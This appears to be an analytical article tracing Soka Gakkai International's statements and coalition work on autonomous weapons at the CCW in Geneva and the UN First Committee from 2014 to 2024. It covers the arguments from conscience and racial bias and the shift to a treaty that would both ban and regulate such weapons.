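# Soka Gakkai International's Statements on Autonomous Weapons at the United Nations

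## SGI and the UN meetings where autonomous weapons are discussed

Soka Gakkai International (SGI) is a lay Buddhist organisation that began in Japan and has campaigned against nuclear weapons for decades. In 2018 it joined Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of civil society groups that wants a treaty on autonomous weapons. Once activated, these weapons select targets and apply force to them without further human intervention. Governments debate them mainly at the meetings of a weapons treaty in Geneva and in a committee of the UN General Assembly in New York. SGI has no vote in either, but it can speak, write, co-sign statements and host panels, which differ considerably in official standing.

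The movement dates from 1930, when two Japanese schoolteachers, Tsunesaburo Makiguchi and Josei Toda, founded a society for educational reform. According to SGI's *Our History*, it grew into an organisation of lay Buddhists who hoped to reform society through change in individuals. The Pluralism Project's *Soka Gakkai International*, an outside account, adds that the group soon attached itself to Nichiren Shoshu, a sect of Nichiren Buddhism, and that formal ties ended in the early 1990s. The Pluralism Project puts the membership at about 10 million, while SGI's *About Us* gives over 12 million.

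SGI's *Disarmament* traces the organization's work on nuclear weapons to a 1957 speech in Yokohama. Toda, the movement's second president, condemned nuclear weapons before 50,000 young people and called on them to work for their abolition. SGI now belongs to both the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons and Stop Killer Robots.

SGI has held consultative status, a form of accreditation, with the UN's Economic and Social Council since 1983, and its Office for UN Affairs works from New York and Geneva. The status gives SGI access to UN meetings but does not make its views those of the UN. The United Nations' *Working with ECOSOC* (2018), a guide for prospective applicants, mentions opportunities "to network and lobby".

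### What an autonomous weapon is, and what control of one would take

Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI) makes the Harpy, a cross between a drone and a missile. A crew launches the weapon towards an area where they expect enemy air defences. It circles there while its seeker scans for radar signals, and when it finds a radar of the right type, it dives and destroys it. IAI's *HARPY* (2025), a sales brochure, calls the weapon "fully autonomous" and "fire and forget". For years, campaigners used "fully autonomous" as an accusation, applying it to weapons that operate without meaningful human control.

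The Harpy fits the definition of an autonomous weapon that the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) shares with many states. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* defines such a weapon as one that triggers its own strike when its sensors detect something that matches a general "target profile". The user does not choose, or even know, the specific target or the exact time and place of the strike. A Harpy crew chooses a category of target (radars) and an area, but which radar the weapon hits, and when, depends on which radars are transmitting as it flies past.

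This definition does not require artificial intelligence, or even recent technology. IAI claims over forty years of operational experience with the Harpy. A ban on everything the definition covers would therefore include weapons that armies have had for a long time. Much of the diplomatic argument is about which autonomous weapons to prohibit and which to regulate.

"Meaningful human control" is the standard that campaigners have proposed for drawing that line. It requires people to understand, decide on and answer for each use of force, not merely start the machine. The Harpy's operator would have to know which signals the seeker accepts, how it might go wrong, and what else is transmitting in the search area, such as a civilian airport's radar or a military one parked beside a hospital. Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control*, an article on a military-education website, makes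 knowledge of both the weapon and its surroundings a condition of control, and holds that human input at an earlier stage cannot substitute for control during use. On that view, an engineer who loads a list of radar types months before an attack does not thereby control the attack.

In practice, the operator would need either a way to watch the target and call off the dive, or limits on area and flight time tight enough that the judgement made at launch still holds at impact. Grounded Curiosity cites a 2020 report in which the ICRC and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) called for a combination of controls, including restrictions on the type of target. An identifiable person would also have to be accountable for the strike afterwards.

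IAI also sells the smaller Mini Harpy, which has a camera link to a human operator. IAI said in a statement reported by the defence publisher Janes that operators keep control "up to the last moment" and can stop the attack at any stage. This is closer to the standard, though a stop button may not be enough to meet it, because an operator with two seconds and a blurred picture can veto a strike without having understood or decided much.

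The word "meaningful" is in dispute. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the experts' working draft of November 2024 would have prohibited the use of systems that lack "context-appropriate human control and judgement". The 2026 draft kept nearly the same wording. "Context-appropriate" allows the required degree of control to vary with the circumstances, but it leaves open who decides what is appropriate.

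### Geneva: the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons

States adopted the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) in 1980, and it entered into force in 1983. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) describes the treaty's unusual two-part design in *The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons*. A framework treaty contains general provisions, such as how a state joins and how the parties add new rules. Five protocols contain the prohibitions, which cover undetectable fragments, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and explosive remnants of war. A state must accept at least two protocols to join and may decline the rest.

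Opponents of autonomous weapons see the protocol on blinding lasers as an attractive precedent because states adopted it in 1995, before anyone had used such lasers as weapons.

Any of the 128 parties may propose a further protocol at any time, but the Arms Control Association's *Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) At a Glance* notes that all of them must agree to add it.

In 2013 the parties agreed to hold an informal meeting of experts on autonomous weapons, and they held three, in 2014, 2015 and 2016. At the end of 2016 they set up a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which first met in November 2017 and has met every year since. According to Digital Watch, the group is open to all parties, along with other states, international organisations and non-governmental organisations (NGOs). In 2019 the parties endorsed eleven guiding principles that the group had drawn up. From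 2024 the group had the more specific task of formulating "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", which meant writing down what an agreement might contain while leaving open whether it would be legally binding. The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, kept the results in a working draft known as the rolling text.

The GGE cannot open treaty negotiations. It reports to the parties, who decide at their annual meeting or at a Review Conference, held every five years. According to a United Nations transcript of the September 2026 preparations, the subject next went to one of the Review Conference's two main committees, whose work includes considering proposals for new protocols.

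At each of these levels, states decide by consensus. Human Rights Watch's *An Agenda for Action* (2022) quotes a UN legal opinion that defines consensus as "the absence of objection rather than a particular majority". A proposal therefore needs no votes in favour, but any single state can block it, even if it is only an agenda. In March 2022 Russia refused to adopt the GGE's agenda, saying that its representatives could not travel to Geneva. The group lost two of its five days and spent the other three in informal sessions with no procedural weight. Human Rights Watch campaigns for a treaty and described this episode to persuade states to negotiate elsewhere, but a single state's power to block the group is not in doubt. Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) reports that Russia refused the word "negotiate" in the Review Conference's final report in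 November 2026. The conference ended without a decision to open treaty negotiations.

The main reason to keep the talks in the CCW is that the major military powers take part in it. *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society* (Varella, 2024) lists China, France, India, Israel, the United Kingdom and the United States among the states that called the CCW the right or the most appropriate place for the subject when the parties met in November 2024. A treaty that the main military powers ignore would bind mostly states that were never going to build these weapons. Brazil granted that the presence of all the major players was an advantage, but said that it should not become an excuse for indefinite delay. Human Rights Watch gives more weight to the delay and points to the treaties banning anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions, which like-minded states negotiated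 outside the UN.

### New York: the First Committee

The First Committee is the part of the General Assembly that deals with disarmament and international security, and every UN member state sits on it. It meets each autumn to debate and vote on draft resolutions, which then go to the full Assembly for a second vote. Resolutions pass by majority, so a single state cannot block one as it can in Geneva. In the 2025 session, according to the monitoring group Reaching Critical Will, a resolution on disarmament and development passed the committee by 172 votes to 1 and the Assembly by 178 to 1, with one abstention each time.

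These resolutions, however, do not bind states. They are recommendations and are worded as such. The 2025 resolution on autonomous weapons, for example, "calls upon" the CCW's parties to work towards completing their set of elements (Stop Killer Robots, 2025).

A resolution can still have practical effects. The Assembly can instruct the UN Secretariat, for instance to collect views and write a report. It can also convene negotiations on a treaty, which binds the states that join it. The 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons came about this way, and people who have lost hope of consensus in Geneva probably have that example in mind.

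### How an organisation like SGI gets a hearing

NGOs attend CCW meetings as observers, and whether they may speak depends on the meeting's rules of procedure. Rule 49 of the United Nations' *Draft Rules of Procedure of the Third Review Conference* (2006) let NGOs attend public meetings and make written contributions available at their own expense. An NGO could address the plenary only if the presiding officer invited it and the meeting approved, and only on questions in which it had "a special competence".

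In practice, chairs have usually let NGOs speak after the states. Russia has contested this for years. Human Rights Watch reports that in July 2022 Russia and India interrupted an NGO's speech to argue that civil society could not comment on a draft report; other states objected, and the chair let the speaker continue. In November 2024, Russia would accept the rules of procedure only if each NGO spoke once, informally, after states had finished all their business. Other states refused, so the whole three-day meeting was held informally. According to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*, a machine-made transcript of the preparatory meeting in September 2026, Russia accepted the rules for that session on the understanding that NGOs would keep to their areas of expertise and make no accusations against states parties.

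The process is smoother in New York, where civil society groups speak outside the formal meeting. In October 2025 the First Committee set aside at least an hour and a half for them. The United Nations' *Disarmament and International Security Committee*, also a machine-made transcript, records the chair suspending the meeting "to enable us to continue in an informal setting" and giving each speaker three and a half minutes. Delegates stay in their seats and listen during the suspension.

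In either city, it matters whom the speaker represents. An organisation that speaks for itself, as the digital rights group Access Now did that afternoon, is stating its own position. Stop Killer Robots speaks for a coalition of over 270 organisations, including SGI. Its statement is good evidence of the policy SGI agreed to by joining, but weak evidence that SGI contributed to any particular sentence.

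One organisation drafts a joint statement, others endorse it by name, and one representative usually reads it out. For example, Acheson, the director of Reaching Critical Will, drafted a First Committee statement on gender that is in the UN's document library, with the endorsing organisations listed underneath. SGI reports endorsing several joint statements at the 2025 session, including one on emerging technologies. An endorsement shows that an organisation accepted the text, but not who wrote it or which parts the endorser cared about most.

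Written papers can enter the official record more fully than speeches. UNODA's page for the 2026 GGE lists five working papers, each with a UN document number. Egypt submitted the first and Türkiye the fifth. The third, CCW/GGE.1/2026/WP.3, came from the Human Flag Association, which appears to be an NGO. The number makes a paper easy to cite and to find years later, but it does not oblige any state to discuss the paper, which still represents only the view of whoever submitted it.

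The equivalent in New York is a submission to a report by the UN Secretary-General. In resolution 78/241, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2023), the UN General Assembly asked the Secretary-General to gather governments' views on autonomous weapons and write a substantive report reflecting them. It separately invited views from civil society, among others, for inclusion in the report's annex in their original language. An NGO that responds to such an invitation therefore gets its own words into an official UN document under its own name, but in the annex, while the report itself is meant to reflect the views of states.

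Chairs also consult NGOs between sessions. *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* (Acheson, 2026) describes an online meeting that the GGE's chair held for observers in January 2026, where he went through changes to the rolling text. Such a meeting may give an NGO a better chance to influence wording than a speech in plenary, though it produces no decision.

Side events, which are panels held alongside a meeting, often over lunch, have the least official standing. On 4 March 2026, for example, Stop Killer Robots held one from 13:15 to 14:30, between the GGE's morning and afternoon sessions, to launch a publication. Sometimes a government co-hosts, as Canada's defence department did with SIPRI the day before. This may draw more diplomats, but it does not put the discussion in the meeting's official record. For most side events, the surviving evidence is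 a flyer, a concept note, or the organiser's account of what the panellists said.

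## 2014 to 2021: the call for a preemptive ban

SGI traces its opposition to autonomous weapons to its president, Daisaku Ikeda (1928–2023), who published annual peace proposals with advice for governments and the UN. Up to 2021, Ikeda and SGI called for a preemptive ban, a treaty prohibiting fully autonomous weapons before any army deploys them. Ikeda and Hayley Ramsay-Jones, of SGI's Geneva office, both argued against letting a machine choose whom to kill. Ikeda objected that machines lack human conscience, while Ramsay-Jones objected that they pick up human prejudice.

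### Ikeda's argument from conscience

In 2014, the year of the CCW's first informal meeting of experts on autonomous weapons, Ikeda discussed them in a published dialogue with the peace scholar Kevin Clements. Ikeda warned that once someone orders a robotic weapon to attack, it goes on killing "with no possibility of pangs of conscience or remorse". SGI was still quoting the passage in *Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026). Ikeda also compared these weapons to nuclear weapons, arguing that possessing either implies a willingness to annihilate an assumed enemy, including civilians.

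Ikeda developed the warning further in the *2019 Peace Proposal*. He argued that drone strikes had already created a physical disconnect by putting the attacker and the target in different places, and that autonomous weapons would add an "ethical disconnect" by cutting off whoever starts an attack from the fighting itself. A drone pilot who sees a child walk into the picture can still decline to fire, but someone who launched an autonomous weapon an hour earlier may never learn that the child was there.

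Ikeda's main illustration comes from the memoirs of Richard von Weizsäcker, who fought at the siege of Leningrad as a young German infantryman and later became president of Germany. On a night march, von Weizsäcker's column sensed another column approaching and realised it was Russian. Both sides kept quiet and felt their way past each other. In 1973 von Weizsäcker returned to Leningrad as a member of parliament and told guests at a formal banquet that he had taken part in the siege. The guests fell silent, then gradually warmed to him. Ikeda asked whether AI-controlled weapons would leave any chance of refraining from attack as the two columns had, and whether former enemies could meet as they did at the banquet after a war fought by machines.

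Set out as premises and a conclusion, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. People at war sometimes hold back from killing because they recognise the enemy as human, and remorse afterwards helps former enemies to reconcile.
2. An autonomous weapon can neither recognise anyone in this way nor feel remorse, and it isolates the person who launched it from the attack.
3. Fighting with such weapons would therefore remove a restraint on killing and a route to reconciliation.
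4. More accurate targeting would not bring either of them back.
5. States should therefore prohibit the development and use of all lethal autonomous weapons, before anyone deploys them.

Governments disputed the step about accuracy. Some had told the CCW's experts that more precise targeting would reduce civilian deaths. In an interview, IDN-InDepthNews' *Eminent Buddhist Leader Urges Halt to Nuclear Weapons and Killer Robots* (2019), Ikeda replied that he saw the same mentality in attempts to develop "clean" nuclear weapons, and that it was dangerous to assume a distinction between good and bad autonomous weapons. This is a weak answer, because killing fewer civilians would be a strong reason to favour a weapon, and someone could accept everything Ikeda said about conscience and still think the lives saved mattered more. His better reply, made only in passing, was that these weapons would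 lower the threshold for military action. Even precise weapons could then kill more people overall, because there would be more wars.

The Leningrad story is also weaker evidence than it first appears. Von Weizsäcker's army was full of people with consciences, yet it continued a siege that killed a huge number of Russians. The night march shows that soldiers sometimes hold back, but it is little evidence of how often they do.

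If the argument works, it shows that a person must be able to call off the attack while it is happening, and must know enough about the people under attack for conscience to affect that decision. That comes close to meaningful human control, but Ikeda did not turn it into a standard. In the interview he cited the ICRC's view that humans need to keep control during development, activation and operation, but he did not discuss how much control is enough, or whether one operator could supervise twenty weapons at once.

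Ikeda also did not define the weapons precisely. Landmines lack a conscience too, and he mentioned them, along with the V-1 flying bombs of the Second World War, as earlier weapons that worked without an operator. He treated the new weapons differently because AI might make them act in unexpected or inexplicable ways, a reason he took from the UN's disarmament agenda. That may be true, but it is separate from the argument about conscience, and it would not cover an autonomous weapon that is simple and predictable.

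The missing definition also affects whether a ban would have been "preemptive." Ikeda said that no country had yet deployed lethal autonomous weapons, and he cited the ban on blinding lasers as a precedent. He must have had a narrower class in mind than the ICRC's, which includes the already deployed Harpy, and a treaty would have had to define where that narrower class began.

He asked states to convene a conference promptly and negotiate a ban. He counted 26 states that had called for a total ban at an experts' meeting in April 2018, and he wanted countries such as Japan, which had said it would not develop these weapons, to work with those states.

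### Joining the coalition

SGI joined the coalition in 2018, when it was still called the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. In *Stopping Killer Robots*, SGI says it joined because it believes in human dignity and thinks nobody should delegate life-and-death decisions to machines. Like Ikeda, the coalition already wanted a preemptive ban. Speaking for the coalition at the CCW's annual meeting that November, Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch described it in *Statement on the Way Forward* (2018) as 87 organisations in 49 countries that had come together "to preemptively ban fully autonomous weapons".

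SGI put its name to two statements at the First Committee in October 2018, both mainly about nuclear weapons. Faith Communities Concerned about Nuclear Weapons, a group that includes SGI, presented the joint statement at a side event on 16 October. It had fourteen endorsers, according to SGI's press release, *Faith Communities Call for Urgent Action toward Nuclear Abolition* (2018). The statement was the group's tenth since 2014 and the first to mention autonomous weapons.

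*Interfaith Statement Pushes for Abolition of Nuclear Weapons* (Banerjee, 2018) quotes the text at length. The faith groups doubted that the weapons could tell civilians from combatants, or judge whether the harm to civilians was proportionate. They also worried that opposing systems might react to each other faster than people could intervene, accidentally escalating a conflict. But they asked the General Assembly only to support "substantive discussions" on an instrument to prohibit the weapons. Ikeda went further a few months later and called for a negotiating conference.

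On 17 October SGI handed a written statement in its own name to the committee's vice-chair, Marissa Edwards of Guyana, who passed it on to the chair. A summary on Ikeda's website, *SGI Statement* (2018), covers disarmament education and the treaty banning nuclear weapons but leaves out autonomous weapons. Ikeda, however, quotes a line from the statement that the use of autonomous weapons "undermines the principles of human autonomy, responsibility and dignity". This is the clearest case in the period of SGI presenting its view on autonomous weapons to a UN body by itself. There is no sign that anyone read the statement out to the delegates.

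SGI also gave a presentation at the 16 October side event, which the UN missions of Austria, Nigeria, Thailand and South Africa helped to organise. According to *To Safeguard Future Generations* (2018), the presentation covered the threat of nuclear weapons from a Buddhist perspective. The coalition held a separate side event on killer robots with Austria the next day. The coalition's *UN head calls for a ban* names the three organisations that gave presentations there, and SGI is not one of them. No First Committee side event by SGI on autonomous weapons was found for 2019, 2020 or 2021.

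### SGI's part in the Geneva talks

The talks that SGI hoped to influence by joining the campaign had already stalled by August 2018. Acheson (2018) reported in *New law needed now* that the vast majority of countries wanted to negotiate a binding agreement in 2019, but that the United States and Russia said they would reject a mandate to do so.

SGI seems not to have spoken in its own name at the 2019 meetings in March and August. Reaching Critical Will's *Statements from the 2019 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2019) lists about a dozen organisations and institutes outside government among the speakers, including the coalition, Human Rights Watch, the Future of Life Institute and the Hiroshima Peace Institute, but not SGI. However, it gives no names for most of the informal sessions on 28 and 29 March.

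No floor statement or working paper in SGI's name has turned up for 2018, 2020 or 2021 either. This is weaker evidence than the 2019 list, because the experts' lists of participants and the UN document library could still contain a trace of one. SGI's own accounts also suggest there was none. Its *Report on Disarmament Education Activities* (2022), a short summary for the UN of its work from June 2020 to May 2022, mentions raising awareness with the coalition and supporting the coalition's new documentary, but no statement to the CCW. SGI lists its interfaith statements on its page *Stopping Killer Robots*, and the earliest one addressed to the experts dates from May 2023.

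SGI followed the talks. In his April 2019 interview, Ikeda quoted what the ICRC and Human Rights Watch had told the experts in March. But the evidence suggests that SGI spoke in Geneva through the coalition in these years.

### The argument from racial bias

SGI had more visible influence inside the coalition, on the question of race. In February 2020 the coalition met in Buenos Aires and introduced an updated kit for its campaigners. According to SGI's *Peace Activities Annual Report 2020* (2020), the kit had a new chapter by Ramsay-Jones, *Intersectionality and Racism*. The chapter takes its approach from Black feminism. Intersectionality is the idea that forms of oppression such as racism and misogyny combine, so a Black woman may face something that neither Black men nor white women do.

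Ramsay-Jones describes several ways bias could decide whom a weapon attacks. One is that a system might be worse at recognising some people than others. She cites Joy Buolamwini's study of commercial software that classified faces by gender, which found an error rate of 34.4% for dark-skinned women and a far lower one for white men. A weapon with similar flaws would make more of its mistakes on the people its designers had tested it on least.

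A system that recognised everyone perfectly could still attack people because someone had put them in the wrong category. The most telling evidence comes from gang databases, to which police can add people without suspecting them of any crime or telling them. In New York, 99% of the people in the database were people of colour. A state audit of California's database found 42 babies under a year old, 28 of whom were listed as having admitted to being gang members. The London police had almost 4,000 people in their database, 78% of them black, although by the force's own figures black people made up only 27% of those responsible for violent offences.

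Ramsay-Jones does not claim that any army uses a gang database to choose targets, but an army that wanted a machine to attack members of an armed group would need some profile of a member. Suppose the profile is a man of fighting age who lives in a certain district and is often in touch with known fighters. It would also fit the fighters' cousins and the man who repairs their phones. Better sensors would not help, because these people would match the profile the weapon was given.

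Biased data can also reinforce itself. Ramsay-Jones gives the example of predictive policing, in which police use crime statistics to decide where to patrol. They make more arrests in the areas they patrol heavily, which then seems to confirm that those areas needed the patrols. Automation makes this worse because a biased program can repeat the same judgement wherever anyone uses it, well beyond the limited number of discriminatory cases that a few prejudiced officers would cause.

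Ramsay-Jones also argues that it is already hard in many countries to hold police and soldiers responsible for unlawfully killing people of colour. It would be harder still if a court had to choose between the programmer, the manufacturer and the commanding officer, and none of them could explain why the system had picked the victim.

All of these examples come from policing and civilian technology, so applying them to weapons is an inference. It seems sound for weapons that would pick out people by their faces or behaviour, but it hardly applies to a weapon that homes in on radar signals. By itself, it therefore supports a narrower prohibition than the total ban Ikeda wanted.

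The argument also makes human control look less reassuring. Police officers filled the gang databases, and putting one of them in charge of the weapon would not remove the prejudice. Ikeda relied on a soldier's conscience to prevent an attack, while Ramsay-Jones gives reasons to think conscience protects some people much better than others. The two positions are compatible if the claim is only that machines would be worse, because a prejudiced soldier can still hesitate and a court can try them. SGI probably believed this, but neither Ikeda nor Ramsay-Jones made the comparison explicitly in these texts.

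The coalition's steering committee set up a working group on intersectionality, which first met officially in August 2020. SGI's *Taking an Intersectional Approach to Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2020) names the three founding members as Ramsay-Jones, Thompson Chengeta of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, and Wanda Muñoz of SEHLAC, a Latin American network. The group's main job was to make the coalition more diverse and to advise the steering committee on inequality within it. It was also meant to help the coalition apply an intersectional approach to its work.

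SGI and the coalition then cohosted the Humanitarian Disarmament Forum, an annual gathering for campaigners, on the theme of race and intersectionality. The first part, held alongside the First Committee in October 2020, drew 115 participants, who discussed in groups how racism affected the communities they worked in. Ramsay-Jones spoke at the last part in November 2021, according to SGI's *SGI Cohosts Humanitarian Disarmament Forum* (2021). Because the campaigners were meeting with one another, the forum is evidence of SGI's standing in the movement but not of what it told governments.

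### The interfaith plea of February 2021

On 4 February 2021, SGI, the World Council of Churches and Pax Christi Northern California issued the joint statement *A Plea for Preserving Our Shared Humanity*. They timed it for the first International Day of Human Fraternity, a UN observance, and published it to support the coalition, outside any UN disarmament meeting. Soka Gakkai International's *Joint Interfaith Statement on Killer Robots* (2021) lists 38 endorsing organisations as of July that year. Many were Christian, but the Buddhist Council of New York and the Muslim Peace Fellowship also signed.

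The three organisations drew on both lines of argument. They began from "the inalienable dignity of the human person" and held that nobody should reduce a person to a set of numbers. In extracts published by Ekklesia (2021), they added that machine learning tends to repeat existing biases, harming vulnerable people, and that fully autonomous weapons would make it easier to start wars. They also worried about domestic use in policing and border control. A CCW protocol might do little about these uses, since the convention deals with armed conflict.

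SGI joined a statement asking UN member states to preserve meaningful human control over the use of force. Its notice of the statement, *SGI Joins Call for Ban on Killer Robots* (2021), adds a call for a preemptive ban on fully autonomous weapons. The two demands are compatible because campaigners used "fully autonomous" to mean weapons without meaningful human control, but they leave open what states should do about autonomous weapons that remain under such control. By August 2021, Human Rights Watch (2021) had proposed prohibiting some autonomous weapons and regulating the rest, a combination SGI later backed.

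### The joint statements of October 2021

SGI signed four joint civil society statements delivered at the First Committee on 8 October 2021. According to its *Peace Activities Annual Report 2021* (2021), the statements covered gender and disarmament, protection of the environment in armed conflict, young people's role in disarmament and disarmament education, and humanitarian disarmament, which focuses on the harm weapons do to people.

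The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Civil Society Statement on Race and Intersectionality in Humanitarian Disarmament* (2021) mentions autonomous weapons. Farah Bogani of the Campaign drafted and delivered it, with input from three colleagues and from Ramsay-Jones, the only contributor from another organisation. It lists 84 supporters at delivery, including SGI, and 99 by 21 October.

Bogani told the committee that weapons do the most harm to people who are already marginalised. She cited the nuclear tests that displaced Indigenous and Pacific Islander communities, and drone strikes that perpetuate racial and gender biases. She mentioned autonomous weapons in one sentence, warning that algorithmic bias in them could entrench "historical systems of oppression". This is recognisably Ramsay-Jones's argument, although the credits do not show which passages she worked on. Bogani also asked whose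 voices were missing from disarmament talks, and Ramsay-Jones had asked campaigners to consider much the same question about their own organisations. SGI's signature is good evidence that it wanted governments to hear the argument about race, but since Bogani did not ask for a treaty or a ban on autonomous weapons, it does not show what law SGI wanted at the time.

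## 2022 to 2024: a treaty of bans and rules

Between 2022 and 2024, SGI replaced its call for a preemptive ban with a call for a two-part treaty. The treaty would ban autonomous weapons that target people or that nobody can meaningfully control, and set rules for the rest. Stop Killer Robots had worked out this structure by the end of 2019.

### From one ban to a two-part treaty

In 2018 the coalition saw no need to add rules on use to a ban. Human Rights Watch (2018), speaking for the coalition at the CCW that April, said that requiring meaningful human control and prohibiting the weapons were "two sides of the same coin". But whether people control a weapon often depends on how they use it. A crew that sends a Harpy over a small stretch of desert for ten minutes knows far more about what it might hit than a crew that sends one over the edge of a city for hours. A ban on types of weapon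 would treat both uses the same way, so distinguishing between them requires rules on use.

Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch drafted such rules in Stop Killer Robots' *Key Elements of a Treaty on Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2019). States would accept a general obligation to keep meaningful human control over the use of force and prohibit weapons that are unacceptable by their nature. For every other weapon that selects targets from sensor data, they would have "positive obligations", such as making sure operators understand the weapon and limiting where and how long it can operate. Campaigners and diplomats call this combination of prohibitions and obligations the "two-tier" approach.

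In that first version, Docherty wrote only that a treaty "could" ban weapons that target people. Stop Killer Robots' *Advisory Note on Autonomous Weapon Systems that Target Humans* (2021) firmly recommended such a ban, even for weapons under meaningful human control. The ICRC had called for a treaty with much the same structure two months earlier, according to Human Rights Watch (2021).

The treaty would ban a small armed drone sent over a valley for twenty minutes to attack any heat source with the shape and movement of a person, even if the commander knew the valley well and could call off the attack. The coalition mainly objects that the drone would kill people for matching a pattern in sensor data. It also argues that whether a person is a lawful target must be judged case by case, and that a heat sensor is poorly suited to detecting whether a soldier is surrendering. Clearing civilians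 out of the valley first would not answer the objection, because it would leave them responsible for avoiding the weapon. The ban would not apply if an operator had to approve each shot, because the drone would then not be an autonomous weapon.

The treaty would ban a missile that seeks out military trucks if its software keeps adjusting the target profile during the flight. The missile does not target people, but nobody can meaningfully control it, because whoever launches it cannot know what it will eventually count as a truck. Stop Killer Robots' *Our policies* classes a weapon as impossible to meaningfully control if the type of target can change without human approval, or if users cannot limit the area or duration of the attack.

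The Phalanx, a gun on American warships that automatically shoots down incoming missiles, would fall under the rules. In *Key Elements of a Treaty on Fully Autonomous Weapons*, a question-and-answer companion to the earlier paper, Docherty (2020) notes that the gun works within tight limits in a fairly controlled setting, fires at munitions, and has a human override. Docherty thought a treaty would be unlikely to restrict it. The Harpy would probably belong in the same class, provided its crew kept the search area small enough and the flight time short enough.

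The coalition would ban a weapon that recognises and attacks soldiers who have climbed out of a tank, but not necessarily one that homes in on the tank and could kill them inside it, because the second weapon's target profile does not represent people. Human dignity alone does not explain the difference, since nobody decides to kill those particular soldiers in either case. Ikeda's argument from conscience would condemn both weapons.

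The better defence of the line is practical. States already treat anti-personnel mines more strictly than other mines, and the coalition said in 2021 that few armed forces would have to change their practices, because weapons that target people without a human decision were not widely used. But by accepting the line, SGI settled for a narrower law than its president's moral argument seemed to require.

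SGI followed the coalition on the structure of the treaty. In February 2021, fifteen months after Docherty's first paper, SGI was still calling for a preemptive ban. The wording had changed by May 2022, when Soka Gakkai International's *SGI Supports Launch Of "Immoral Code" Film Calling for New International Law* (2022) promoted a documentary whose makers wanted "new international law". The earliest text with SGI's name on it that clearly includes both bans and rules dates from May 2023. SGI also had some influence on the coalition, whose 2021 note cites "an international interfaith statement" as evidence of public opposition to weapons that target people. This was probably the plea that SGI had helped to issue that February.

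### The interfaith statement of May 2023

In February 2023 several of the coalition's religious members formed an interfaith group at a meeting in Costa Rica. The group delivered a joint statement to the GGE in Geneva during its session of 15 to 19 May. The text published by the World Council of Churches lists fifteen endorsing organisations, including SGI, the council itself and Pax Christi International. Six were from New Zealand, and SGI appears to have been the only Buddhist one. The 2021 plea had more than twice as many endorsers.

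The faith groups called digital dehumanisation, a term that comes from the coalition, "fundamentally repulsive" to anyone who believes in human dignity and the worth of human life. Soka Gakkai International's *SGI Participates in Seminal Conferences on Autonomous Weapons Systems in Costa Rica* (2023) defines it as reducing people to data that is then used to make decisions or take actions that affect their lives. This definition is so broad that it would include a hospital's booking system. In a later report to the UN on its educational work, SGI narrowed it to decisions and actions that affect people adversely. The gang databases that Ramsay-Jones had written about fit the narrower definition well, and a weapon that attacks whoever matches a profile is the extreme case. SGI also helped to spread the idea when one of its representatives hosted the six videos that launched the coalition's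 campaign on digital dehumanisation in December 2022.

The faith groups also said in the statement that machines "will never have human consciousness or awareness" and will never feel empathy, compassion, love or hate, and that many AI scientists largely agree. They concluded from this that states should strengthen the moral barrier against leaving decisions about life and death to machines.

This is a risky basis for the argument. "Never" is a much stronger claim than the groups needed, and they cited no scientist to support it. If a machine did become conscious, their reasoning would seem to give it more right to decide who dies, which they surely did not intend. Including hate in the list also helps the other side, since soldiers have committed massacres out of hatred, and a weapon that cannot hate would lack that motive. The objection to treating people as data is stronger because it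 does not depend on what machines might one day feel.

The groups asked UN member states to use regulation to protect meaningful human control over weapons "with limited autonomy". They also wanted a worldwide prohibition, backed by enforcement, on any autonomous weapon that targets people or rules out such control. These are the two parts of the coalition's treaty in slightly different words. The groups welcomed the support of most states at the CCW for negotiating a binding instrument, but complained that ten years of work there had produced little practical progress.

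Richard Moyes, of the campaign group Article 36, reported in *UN expert talks on autonomous weapons continue to go round in circles* (2023) that on the session's last day, Friday 19 May, the meeting made observer states, international organisations and civil society leave at Russia's insistence. Many states objected, but the chair, the Brazilian ambassador Damico, ruled that they had to go, according to Stop Killer Robots' *Convention on Conventional Weapons runs out of road* (2023). The remaining states adopted a report at about one in the morning. Its main conclusion was that nobody must use autonomous weapons that cannot be used in compliance with humanitarian law, which Moyes reasonably called circular.

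### Statements in SGI's own name

SGI also made the case on its own, mostly at conferences that governments held outside the UN. On 24 February 2023 Hayato Yamashita, its coordinator for peace and global issues, spoke for SGI at a conference of Latin American and Caribbean states in Costa Rica and urged governments to reject the idea that it is "permissible to leave the decisions of life and death to machines". SGI's short notice, *SGI Representative Speaks at Conference on Autonomous Weapons*, says the statement called for a treaty "regulating autonomy in weapon systems" and does not mention a ban.

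By September, SGI was asking for both bans and rules. It helped to organise a Caribbean Community (CARICOM) conference in Trinidad and Tobago, where Yamashita called for negotiations on a treaty "to prohibit and regulate" autonomy in weapons, according to Soka Gakkai International's *SGI Joins CARICOM Conference on Autonomous Weapons*. The Caribbean governments adopted a declaration that asks for bans on uncontrollable weapons and on weapons used against people, and for regulation of others. Stop Killer Robots' *Historic Declaration Adopted at CARICOM Conference* also quotes a passage urging states to take "an intersectional approach" to discrimination, the subject on which Ramsay-Jones spoke at the conference. SGI had better access to the governments there than it usually had in Geneva, but none of this proves that it supplied the wording.

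On 30 April 2024, Yamashita repeated the call for a treaty to prohibit and regulate autonomous weapons in Vienna, where the Austrian government had gathered more than 140 states. Two days earlier, at a workshop for campaigners, he had used Ikeda's idea of an "ethical disconnect". Soka Gakkai International's *SGI Participates at 2024 Vienna Conference on Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2024) explains this as the attacker and the target being in different places. That is only what Ikeda called the physical disconnect, so the summary omits the part of his argument specific to autonomous weapons.

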